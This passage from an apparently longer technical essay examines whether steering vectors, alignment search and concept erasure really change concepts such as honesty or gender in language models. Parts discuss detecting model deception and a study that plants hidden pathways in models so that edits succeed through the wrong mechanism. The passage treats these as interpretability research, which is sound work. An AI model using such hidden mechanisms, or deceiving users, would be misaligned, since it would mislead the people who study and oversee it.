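Model B: 50 + 9 × (name number) + 1 × (pronoun number)

| Activation (name, pronoun) | Gender | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Male | 60 | 60 |
| (−2, 0), from a woman's name | Female | 40 | 32 |
| (0, −2), from "she" in the letter | Female | 40 | 48 |

In model A, changing the applicant from male to female lowers the probability by 20 points whichever activation pattern the experimenter uses. Gender is therefore a usable variable in this model, and the experimenter doesn't need to say how she set it. In model B, the same change lowers the probability by either 28 or 12 points depending on the pattern, so the intervention is ambiguous.

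Averaging can hide this. An experimenter who uses the two patterns equally often will report an effect of 20 points for both models. If three-quarters of her patterns come from names, she will report 24 for model B. Both figures are correct averages, but they depend on her choice of texts as well as on the model.

A coarse outcome can hide it too. Suppose model B invites everyone who scores at least 50. It then rejects both women and invites the man, so the swaps agree perfectly with a coarse model in which gender determines the decision. Now give all three applicants an extra qualification worth 10 points. Their scores become 70, 42 and 58, and the two "female" patterns lead to different decisions. Perfect accuracy on the original applicants wouldn't have revealed this. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the related criticism that the accuracy score compares only the outputs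 of the two models and ignores the variables and equations behind them.

The experimenter could replace "gender" with two variables, one for the name and one for the pronouns, much as Mossé and colleagues consider splitting gender into four values. That would describe model B better, but the description would no longer include "the effect of gender".

Something like this may happen in real models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) studies how models choose a pronoun when a passage mentions more than one person. In one example, the passage refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". The last sentence returns to the technician and leaves a blank for the pronoun. A model that tracks which pronoun goes with the technician will write "they". One that repeats the latest pronoun will write "she", and one that relies on stereotypes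 about technicians will write "he".

Alignment search found evidence of all three mechanisms in the models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best accuracies in an initial search were 78% for remembering the pronoun, 78% for repeating the latest one and 74% for the stereotype. No single mechanism explained the models' behaviour, but mixtures of the three accounted for 91–99.5% of it. The mechanisms for remembering and stereotyping overlapped, while the one for repetition was more distinct. An experimenter could change "the technician's gender" in several places in such a model, and these may not be interchangeable.

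### Can every network match every algorithm?

Rotating activations before swapping them seems harmless, since it changes only the axes. But nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for its task. They assume that:

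- the possible inputs form a list, as texts do, even if the list is infinite;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm;
- the network performs the task correctly.

They consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, although they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

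Roughly, the result holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each activation corresponds to exactly one input, so the map can identify the base and the source, look up the algorithm's answer after the swap, and send the network to an activation that produces this answer. The network then agrees perfectly with the algorithm, but only because the map supplies the answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

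Sutter and colleagues' experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should write "Juana". The researchers tested an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. With flexible maps, they reached 100% accuracy even on untrained language models with random weights. A sufficiently flexible search could presumably find an "honesty variable" in an untrained network too.

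This is a serious objection to the abstraction view, because it means that a consistent alignment shows very little by itself. It is less serious for researchers who use only rotations. In the same experiments, linear maps became more accurate during training at about the time the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

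### Restricting the maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network matched to an algorithm by an unrestricted map implements that algorithm in a minimal sense, since an experimenter could use the map to control the network. They deny that this always explains what the network does.

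People who hold this view think a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, she must have been doing something narrower. Similarly, a variable for whether a price lies between two numbers should still work when the price is in Turkish lira.

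Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this requirement. When they trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, as it would be for a lookup table that contained only the training names.

The argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction, so a linear map is more likely to find something the network uses. But linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

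A simplified version of their example shows how a model can seem to fit a higher-level description in which gender controls the verb. Suppose an activation has a gender number, which no later layer uses, and a verb number, which produces "is" when negative and "are" when positive. The activation for the man is (−2, −1) and the one for the woman is (2, −1), so both produce "is". Now change the man's activation along the direction halfway between the two axes until its position in that direction matches the woman's. This adds 2 to both numbers, giving (0, 1), and the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because moving along this direction changes both numbers, which the model keeps separate.

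Maps only slightly more flexible than rotations were enough to find this false rule in a real language model, and the rule also worked on sentences outside the training set. So success on new sentences isn't enough to show that a rule is true if they are too similar to the training sentences.

Researchers found a less obvious case in arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91, and a plausible higher-level description of how it does this includes a variable for carrying the one. Swapping the supposed carry variable changed the answer to 81, as that description predicts. But removing the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model doesn't normally use them for carrying, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

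An alignment therefore needs evidence that the network uses the variable when nobody is intervening. The geometry can provide some of this evidence, because for a genuine feature, the direction that separates the inputs should also change the output. In the false cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Another worry is that a swap might work by pushing activations into states that ordinary text never produces. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) created such cases by planting hidden pathways in language models.

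### What intervening on honesty would take

The abstraction view doesn't rule out interventions on honesty, but it asks for much more than a vector and a higher score. The researcher first needs a coarse model that says what honesty does. A very simple one might be:

- If honesty is high, the model asserts what it represents as true.
- If honesty is low, the model asserts what the user hopes to hear.

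Suppose a researcher adds a vector that she believes makes a model more honest, but it actually makes the model pessimistic. When a user asks whether a bridge is safe, the model always says no.

| Model represents the bridge as | User hopes to hear | Answer if honesty is low | Answer if honesty is high | Answer with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
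| Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

If she tests only unsafe bridges and hopeful users, as in the first row, the vector will seem to make the model perfectly honest. Over all four rows, the model with the vector gives the honest answer only half the time. She could say that she intervened on honesty only if the model gave the honest answer in every row, and did so on topics unlike those she used to find the vector.

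An interchange intervention would be a stricter test. The researcher could take the supposed honesty value from a conversation about a medicine and put it into the conversation about the bridge. The model's answer should then match what it represents as true about the bridge. If the swap also changes what the model represents as true, or carries over information about the medicine, the value contains more than honesty. Different honesty vectors should also agree with one another, unlike the two "female" patterns in model B.

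The coarse model itself might be wrong. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that observed behaviour alone isn't enough to identify a deceptive mechanism, and that the objective a model's deception seems to serve may come from training, the prompt or the software around the model. A model that repeats what users hope to hear might have the objective of pleasing them, or it might be continuing the conversation in a typical way. The table would look the same in both cases, but an intervention meant to change the model's honesty might have to change different parts of the system in each.

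If a model always asserts what it represents as true, its honesty may lie in the equation that connects its representations to its assertions, rather than in a variable that could be high or low. The framework allows this because Geiger, Harding and Icard include interventions that replace one equation with another. "We made the model honest" would then mean that the edit replaced "assert what the user hopes to hear" with "assert what you represent as true". We could test that claim with the same four rows.

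Either way, the researcher must be able to fill in the first column without relying on the model's answers. She therefore needs a second alignment, from activations to what the model represents as true, which must pass the same tests. If she can freely adjust both alignments until the table comes out right, she may have fitted the concept of honesty to the network rather than found it there.

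## Does the edit change one thing, and only that thing?

Suppose a researcher adds a vector and reports that it made a model more honest. That is true only if "more honest" refers to a definite change and the vector affects the answers by making that change, not by some other route. On the manipulation view, the label "honesty" is justified only if other vectors with the same label have the same effect. On the causal-model view, the edit must not be fat-handed, meaning it must not also change other things that affect the answers. On the abstraction view, the edit has to work through something the unedited network also uses. On the constitutive view, no edit will change one thing alone, at least for gender.

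### Vectors that the outputs can't tell apart

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't single out one vector as the right one for a trait. For a small edit, the change in the output is roughly

change in output = strength × J × v

Here v is the vector, and J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each number in the activation. If the outputs don't respond to some other vector, v₀, then J × v₀ = 0, and adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v.

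Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and everything later in the network depends only on the first minus the second. Adding (3, 4), (5, 6) or (−4, −3) lowers that difference by 1, even though (−4, −3) points almost the opposite way from (3, 4). The three vectors differ only along (1, 1), which doesn't affect the output, so we can't use outputs to single out one of them as the correct vector.

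Real models may or may not have directions like this. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers and the model's vocabulary is much larger, so every direction could in principle affect the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect that far fewer do, because a model's outputs vary in limited ways. They illustrate this with 3,100 directions that affect the outputs and 996 that don't, but they didn't measure this split. The same directions would also have to leave the outputs unchanged on every prompt. If the directions that have no effect differ between prompts, testing more prompts will narrow down the candidates.

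The argument weakens the manipulation view less than it might seem to, because two vectors with the same effect on every output are two versions of one treatment, and the intervention is still well defined. The argument does undermine the claim that a particular vector *is* the model's representation of a trait, which the phrase "the honesty direction" suggests.

### How good is the experimental evidence?

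Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they computed a difference-of-averages vector from 50 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same topic. They then made an altered version by adding a random vector at right angles to the original. Using each version, they generated ten texts for each of 100 new prompts and scored them from 0 to 1, mainly by counting marker words.

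The scores hardly differed. Cohen's d measures such a gap by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, and by convention anything below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.08 for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama.

This is weak evidence for their conclusion, partly because the altered vectors may have been so close to the originals that anyone would expect them to have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that they chose the random part so that the altered vector was about as long as the original. But adding something at right angles always makes a vector longer, so the lengths can only match if the random part is small. If the altered vector is at most 5% longer, it points within 18 degrees of the original. An appendix gives the random part a length of 1 instead, but the paper never gives the length of the original. If the original's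 length were 10, the random part would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

More strangely, the random vectors achieved between 96% and 101% of the original vector's score when used without it. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as further support for their theory, but the theory predicts the opposite, since a direction that doesn't affect the outputs should do nothing on its own. It is also hard to believe that a random direction makes text as formal as one derived from formal text.

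Another possible explanation is that neither vector had much effect. If unsteered texts already score 0.90 for formality and both vectors leave the score there, the random vector will appear "100% as effective" as the original. The paper's figures are consistent with this, since differences of up to 0.022 amounted to less than 2.5% of the formality scores, so those scores were around 0.9. The paper compares the two vectors at four strengths, but it has no table comparing steered with unsteered scores. The two vectors could score similarly at every strength without either one increasing formality.

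Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted from the theory that the scores under the two vectors would be highly correlated, but with ten random vectors per trait, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. This doesn't refute the theory, because randomness in choosing tokens would lower the correlations.

A fair test would be to find a direction that doesn't affect the outputs and add a vector v₀ along it that is as long as the original edit v. Venkatesh and Kurapath roughly estimate that only 20–25% of a random vector's squared length lies in such directions. The test would be convincing if, for example, the formality score were 0.5 with no edit, 0.5 with v₀ alone, and 0.8 with either v or v + v₀, but their results include nothing like this.

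There is better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, derived vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This gives some support for naming an edit after a behaviour rather than a vector. However, Braun scored the vectors on questions with two possible answers, and vectors that perform similarly on those questions could still have different effects in a long conversation.

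Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions under which the outputs would identify a single vector. Their most practical suggestion, which they haven't tested, is to compare vectors from different contexts. Formality goes with jargon in academic writing, a professional tone in business and precise wording in law, so whatever the vectors from all three share is more likely to be formality. For honesty, the contexts might be medical advice, sales and reports on the model's own work.

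### The same vector has different effects on different inputs

Even the same vector at the same strength doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Adding a vector turns the activation towards the concept direction and also changes its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates these two changes.

Suppose the concept direction is (1, 0) and the experimenter adds (3, 0) at every token:

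| Activation | After the edit | Share of its length along the direction | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | from 0 to 0.60 | +25% |
| (0, 12) | (3, 12) | from 0 to 0.24 | +3% |

An edit of the same size turns a shorter activation much further than a longer one. In seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, Aparin and Gaintseva found that an activation's direction carried nearly all the information about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes did about as well with the direction alone as with the whole activation, and little better than guessing with the length alone.

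The length still affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned every activation strongly and by a controlled amount, making the activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 (lower perplexity means better predictions). The scores for the concept stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried. So "turn the activation this far towards positive sentiment" is close to well defined if the outcome is sentiment, but not if the outcome is fluency.

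Braun studied variation between whole inputs, using 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Earlier research had found that a vector can work on average but do nothing on some questions, or push the answer the wrong way. Braun found that vectors were more reliable when the examples used to build them agreed with each other. For example, if two pairs of prompts give the differences (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), the average is (2, 0), which resembles both. If they give (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which resembles neither very closely. Vectors were also more reliable when the two groups of activations overlapped less along them.

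An intervention is still well defined when its effect varies in this way, since each question has a definite outcome with the vector and without it. But the average effect can mislead. Suppose a vector raises the chance of an honest answer by 10 points on 80 questions and lowers it by 10 points on another 20. The average is a gain of 6 points, though no single question changes by that amount. On the manipulation view, this average can count as the vector's effect on that set of questions. On the abstraction view, the vector can't count as an intervention on honesty unless the coarse model also predicts the 20 failures.

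Braun's explanation is that a single direction is often too simple to capture a behaviour. If so, some of these failures may occur because one name covers several phenomena, as with "impaired concentration".

### Activations that ordinary text never produces

An edit can also go wrong by putting the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues examined three common kinds of edit in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), including adding the difference between two average activations and the interchange interventions used in alignment search. In each case, the edited activations differed more from ordinary activations than samples of ordinary activations differed from each other.

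When an edit combines parts of two ordinary activations, it is hard to keep the result within the normal range. Suppose all the ordinary activations for some class lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the range at a distance of about 1.41. Grant and colleagues proved that some such combination will fall outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes.

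Pushing an activation outside its usual range is often harmless. The added part may lie in a direction that later layers ignore, or later layers may respond only to whether a number is positive, so raising it from 2 to 20 changes nothing. It does harm when the new activation switches on a part of the network that ordinary text leaves off. Grant and colleagues built a small example, a network that adds up three units and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero and as B otherwise. The experimenter steers B inputs towards A using the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

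| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B inputs into A, the first through unit 3, which no unedited input activates, and the second through unit 1, which also responds to a genuine A. From the totals alone, the vector would seem to work equally well on both.

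Unit 3 can also cause problems later. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, which depends partly on unit 3 and partly on the context. The network still classifies the steered first B as A in most contexts, but it answers C once the context contributes more than 0.75, compared with 1.25 without the edit. An experimenter who tested only weak contexts would miss this side effect. Grant and colleagues call such changes in behaviour *dormant* and note that finding all of them would require testing every possible context.

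On the causal-model view, the harm depends on the claim being made. Both B inputs equally support the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A, but the first is no evidence for a claim about how the network normally tells A from B. Both edits are legitimate operations on the activation, and the problem arises only when someone describes them as operations on "A-ness".

### The dispute over dormant pathways

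Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a case in which an edit succeeds perfectly through a part of the network that is normally inactive. It takes only three units. The first copies the input, but nothing later uses it. The second is always 0, though the output would count it twice if it weren't. The third copies the input and determines the output:

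output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. If we take the first case and give it the second case's position along the direction halfway between the first two units, both of those units increase by 2. The units are then (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This direction combines information from the first unit with influence from the second, though the network itself never connects the two. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the direction stores the input, because the swap has exactly the same effect as swapping the third unit. Checking the size of the edit wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the edit moves the activation by only 2.8, while the two ordinary activations are 5.7 apart.

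Makelov and colleagues propose a test for this illusion. The experimenter removes the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeats the swap with the rest. Here that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the swap does nothing. If the effect had remained, it would be evidence against an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real model that had to complete sentences with one of two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares two of their results. Swapping a single direction in one MLP's activation reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but swapping the entire activation didn't reduce it at all. This is suspicious because the direction is only part of the activation. But swapping the direction they considered genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at its site, so such a gap doesn't prove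 that a direction is spurious.

A group led by Zhengxuan Wu replied that such effects can still be meaningful, and doubted that illusions are common in practice. Part of this disagreement is about what an edit is for. Whether a pathway was dormant doesn't matter to someone who only wants to control a model, as long as the control is reliable, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know whether the model represents gender along a direction, or who holds the abstraction view.

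### Planting the wrong mechanism on purpose

Illusions are hard to count in an ordinary model because nobody knows which successful edits used the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen therefore added pathways to four language models themselves. These pathways are inactive on all the test sentences, so the models behave as before, but an edit can activate them. To find out whether a successful edit depended on the added pathways, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back.

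Liu and Chen ran alignment search on models with planted pathways. In their gender task, a model should write "he" after "The king from Paris said that", and a successful edit makes it write "she". For the three types of pathway that push individual units outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on this task came mainly through those pathways. The share was lower on singular and plural verbs, where the models' own signal is strong, at 7% or less in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The search takes whatever route produces the right answer, so a high score is weak evidence about the model's own mechanism if an easier route exists.

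On the gender task, screening out edits that move the activation far from its normal range worked worse than chance. On Liu and Chen's scale, where a perfect warning sign scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5, two standard measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Edits that succeeded through planted pathways tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine edits were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine change often needs a larger one.

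They did better with a method that looks at what happens after the edit. It forces each later unit back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The method scored 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

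Results from the models without planted pathways give Wu's side some support. At most 0.8% of successful edits of the standard kinds relied on units outside their usual range, and at most 0.2% did for differences of averages. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen also barred the search from using the activation's single strongest component and the direction the search had previously found. The search still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, and none of those 2,232 successes looked suspicious. This is probably because the real signal is spread over more directions than the ones they excluded.

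There were exceptions in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the successes on verbs looked suspicious when Liu and Chen restricted the search in this way. The check also misses many cases. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that pushed single units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that didn't. So the danger that Makelov and colleagues described is real when a shortcut exists. There is little sign so far that ordinary edits rely on the kind of shortcut the check can detect, but nobody knows how common the kind it mostly misses is.

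### Keeping edits within the normal range

If odd activations cause some of these problems, researchers could try to avoid producing them. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) do this for concepts whose shape they can map. The days of the week, for example, form a loop in Llama-3.1-8B. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within about 0.22 of the centre, where there are no days. Their method, *manifold steering*, instead follows the curve through Tuesday and Wednesday.

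Manifold steering, which follows the curve, also moved the most likely answer from one day to the next in order, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve stayed about 2.8 times closer to the model's ordinary outputs than those along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the path they found resembled the curve more than the straight line.

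Their best evidence for selectivity comes from an experiment with a 5 × 5 grid that had one word in each square. They gave a model long sequences of words produced by wandering around the grid, and the model's activations came to form a curved sheet with the same layout. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the row and left the column almost unchanged. This fits the causal-model view's ideal of an edit that sets one variable without changing another.

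It isn't clear how to do this for honesty. Wurgaft and colleagues knew in advance how weekdays and grids are arranged, and the outputs named the day or the square directly. Nobody has a comparable description of how honesty is arranged. Their method also replaces the whole activation with a point on the curve. If the activation also holds information about the rest of somebody's résumé, the replacement could erase it.

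Other methods add a penalty for unusual activations while searching for an edit. Grant and colleagues found that a mild penalty brought the edited activations closer to the normal range without making alignment search less accurate. In an artificial task, edits that stayed closer to that range also transferred better to new classes. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity after the edit and tested this on the gender task in GPT-2. The share of successes that came through planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred the search from the genuine directions, 92–100% of the remaining successes were false despite the penalty.

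Keeping an edited activation in the normal range can also conflict with changing only one thing. If nearly all the women in a model's training text are nurses, moving an engineer's activation to where women's activations usually lie would change the occupation too. A defender of the constitutive view would say this results from trying to separate things that belong together. An opponent would answer that a researcher can write sentences about women engineers and see where the model's activations for those sentences lie.

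### Tests for a selective edit

These results suggest some tests that a researcher could run before naming an edit after a concept:

| Test | If the edit passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with no edit and with random vectors of the same length | The vector has an effect of its own, which every view needs | There is nothing to interpret |
| Make the supposed change with several different vectors and compare several outcomes | On the manipulation view, the concept's name is safe for those outcomes | The manipulation view is right to allow only "the effect of this vector" |
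| Measure fluency, general knowledge and other attributes as well | The causal-model view has the isolated change it assumes | The edit is fat-handed, and the causal model needs more variables |
| Drop the part of the edit that later layers ignore, and hold later units to their usual range | The abstraction view gains evidence that the network uses the variable | The edit may control the model but doesn't explain it |
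| Change gender, keep occupation, and compare the result with activations from real texts about such people | Gender is separable from occupation in this model, against the constitutive view | The constitutive view gains support, unless a better edit succeeds |

The comparison with random vectors should come first because it takes little compute and the other tests are much less informative without it. Two honesty vectors that do nothing would pass those other tests, since they would produce the same outcomes, have no side effects and keep every unit in its usual range.

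The tests should also cover contexts unlike those that produced the vector, because a dormant change shows up only in some contexts. If an edit passes in customer service chats, the researcher can say it was selective there, but it might still trigger new behavior when the model writes code or argues with another model.

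## Does erasing gender make a model's decisions unbiased?

If a model's activations contained no information about an applicant's gender, nothing the model computed from them could depend on gender. This makes erasure more appealing than telling a model to be fair. But removing all of that information is hard, and the usual methods offer a much narrower guarantee.

### From word vectors to LEACE

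In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove stereotypes from word vectors, which produced analogies such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". They found a gender direction and subtracted it from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". Three years later, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that a classifier could still recover much of the bias. Words that people stereotype as female still clustered together, even though "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he".

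*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes *iterative nullspace projection* as the next step. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict gender, project out the direction it uses, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat. *LEACE* (2023) describes a test of this method on parts of speech in BERT, a small language model whose activations have 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of them, but a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The effects of such a large edit are hard to attribute to one concept.

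The paper's own method, also called LEACE, deleted only 17 dimensions in the same test. It is based on a theorem about when a linear predictor can learn anything about a concept.

### What equal averages guarantee

A linear predictor multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. According to the theorem, no linear predictor of gender can beat a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if men's and women's activations have the same average. A loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, is *convex* if the loss for an average of predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

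One half of the proof starts by replacing each man's activation with the men's average and each woman's with the women's. Any linear predictor of gender then gives everyone in a group that group's original average prediction, and because the loss is convex, the total loss can't go up. If the two average activations are equal, everyone gets the same prediction, so a constant guess does at least as well as the original predictor.

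Suppose an activation is a single number. Half the members of group A are at −1 and half at +1, while everyone in group B is at 0, so both groups average 0. If the groups are the same size, logistic regression can't learn to tell them apart. It does best by giving everyone a 50% chance of being in A, for an average loss of 0.69. Raising the weight on the activation from 0 to 1 lowers the loss for members of A at +1 but raises it more for those at −1, so the average loss rises to 0.75.

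The groups are still easy to tell apart. A rule that puts everyone below −0.5 in A and everyone else in B gets half of A and all of B right, which is 75%. This rule is also linear, but it is judged by its number of mistakes, which isn't a convex loss. Squaring the number separates the groups completely, since the square is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B. A transformer can do the equivalent with two units in an MLP, one that passes on the number when it is positive and one that passes on its negative when it is negative. Their sum is also 1 for A and 0 for B. Equal averages therefore stop a class of predictors from telling the groups apart, but that class is weaker than the model itself.

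Many edits equalise the averages, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. When researchers erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that also aims to equalise the averages. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. On the manipulation view, "erase parts of speech" isn't yet a well-defined intervention, because even methods with the same linear goal can have different effects.

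### A bias that came back

*LEACE* also includes a test of fairness. The researchers used a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's activations for short biographies. For each profession, they measured bias by comparing how often the classifier was right about men and about women. If it correctly identified 80% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, the gap would be 0.2.

Erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The researchers then retrained the profession classifier on the same edited activations. Accuracy recovered slightly, to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. This undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

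*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves a result that may explain this. If gender and profession are correlated, an edit that gives men and women the same average representation overall can't also do so within each profession, unless it removes all linear information about profession.

Suppose 90% of the men in a dataset are engineers and 10% are nurses, with the reverse for women. A score for engineering skill that depended only on occupation would average 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women. One way to equalise the averages is to take 0.4 from every man and give 0.4 to every woman:

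| Person | Score from occupation alone | Score after equalising averages |
|---|---|---|
| Man, engineer | 1 | 0.6 |
| Woman, engineer | 1 | 1.4 |
| Man, nurse | 0 | −0.4 |
| Woman, nurse | 0 | 0.4 |

Both groups now average 0.5, but a woman scores 0.8 more than a man with the same job. Their original scores were the same, so the erasure created a difference between equally qualified people. Whether this counts as bias depends on what "unbiased" means, but it would surprise most employers.

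He and colleagues tested their theory on images rather than biographies or résumés. In one experiment, they erased the presence of a chest tube from the activations of an X-ray model. Doctors use such tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so the two tend to occur together. After the erasure, a linear classifier's score for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.91 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, nonlinear methods could still pick out those with tubes, scoring 0.77. Equalising the averages within each diagnosis reversed most of the drop in detecting collapsed lungs but hid the tubes no better.

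This conflict doesn't arise when the attribute and the task are unrelated. If an experiment tests every résumé with a man's name and again with a woman's, gender has no connection with qualifications. The conflict could arise for an employer who fits an eraser to real applications.

### Removing more than the linear trace

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls removing a concept so that nonlinear predictors can't recover it "largely an open problem". In Akbari and colleagues' tests, the best earlier methods left race or gender readable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, trains a small network to rewrite the activations to minimise a measure of statistical dependence between them and the concept, which is zero only when the two are independent. After many rounds, even their best nonlinear classifiers did little better than chance at predicting race or gender.

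The rewriting also removed some information about people's professions. The loss was mild for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when the method could use the profession labels, and greater for BERT. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss depends on how each model entangles gender with profession, and isn't necessarily a fact about the world. This is some evidence against the constitutive view as applied to models, because it suggests that a model can represent a person's profession almost separately from gender.

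*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves that erasure can remove gender and nothing else if two conditions hold. The rewritten activation must be independent of gender, and a second network must be able to rebuild the original activation from it when given the gender. The proof assumes that everything else in the original activation is independent of gender. If it isn't, some of the information the researcher wants to keep also reveals gender, and no method can both keep that information and hide gender completely. On a thick account of gender, which includes occupation, the assumption is false by definition.

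Stronger erasers can also add information. In the example with A at −1 and +1, the groups differ in spread rather than average. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) describes a method that removes such differences by transforming each group separately, but warns that this can inject information about the group. *MANCE* (2026) starts by removing differences in average and spread with the same projections for everyone, and tests what probes can still learn about the target concept and a set of control concepts.

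Most of this work feeds edited activations to a separate classifier. Obliviator's output has a new format, so a language model couldn't use it to continue processing a résumé. Researchers who want to change the model's own decisions have mostly used linear edits, which is one reason Karvonen and Marks's experiment is useful.

### Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment

Karvonen and Marks told models to act as a "candidate screening agent", gave them a job description and a résumé, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They used 111 real résumés from information technology and varied the names and pronouns so that each candidate seemed to be a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs about fairness.

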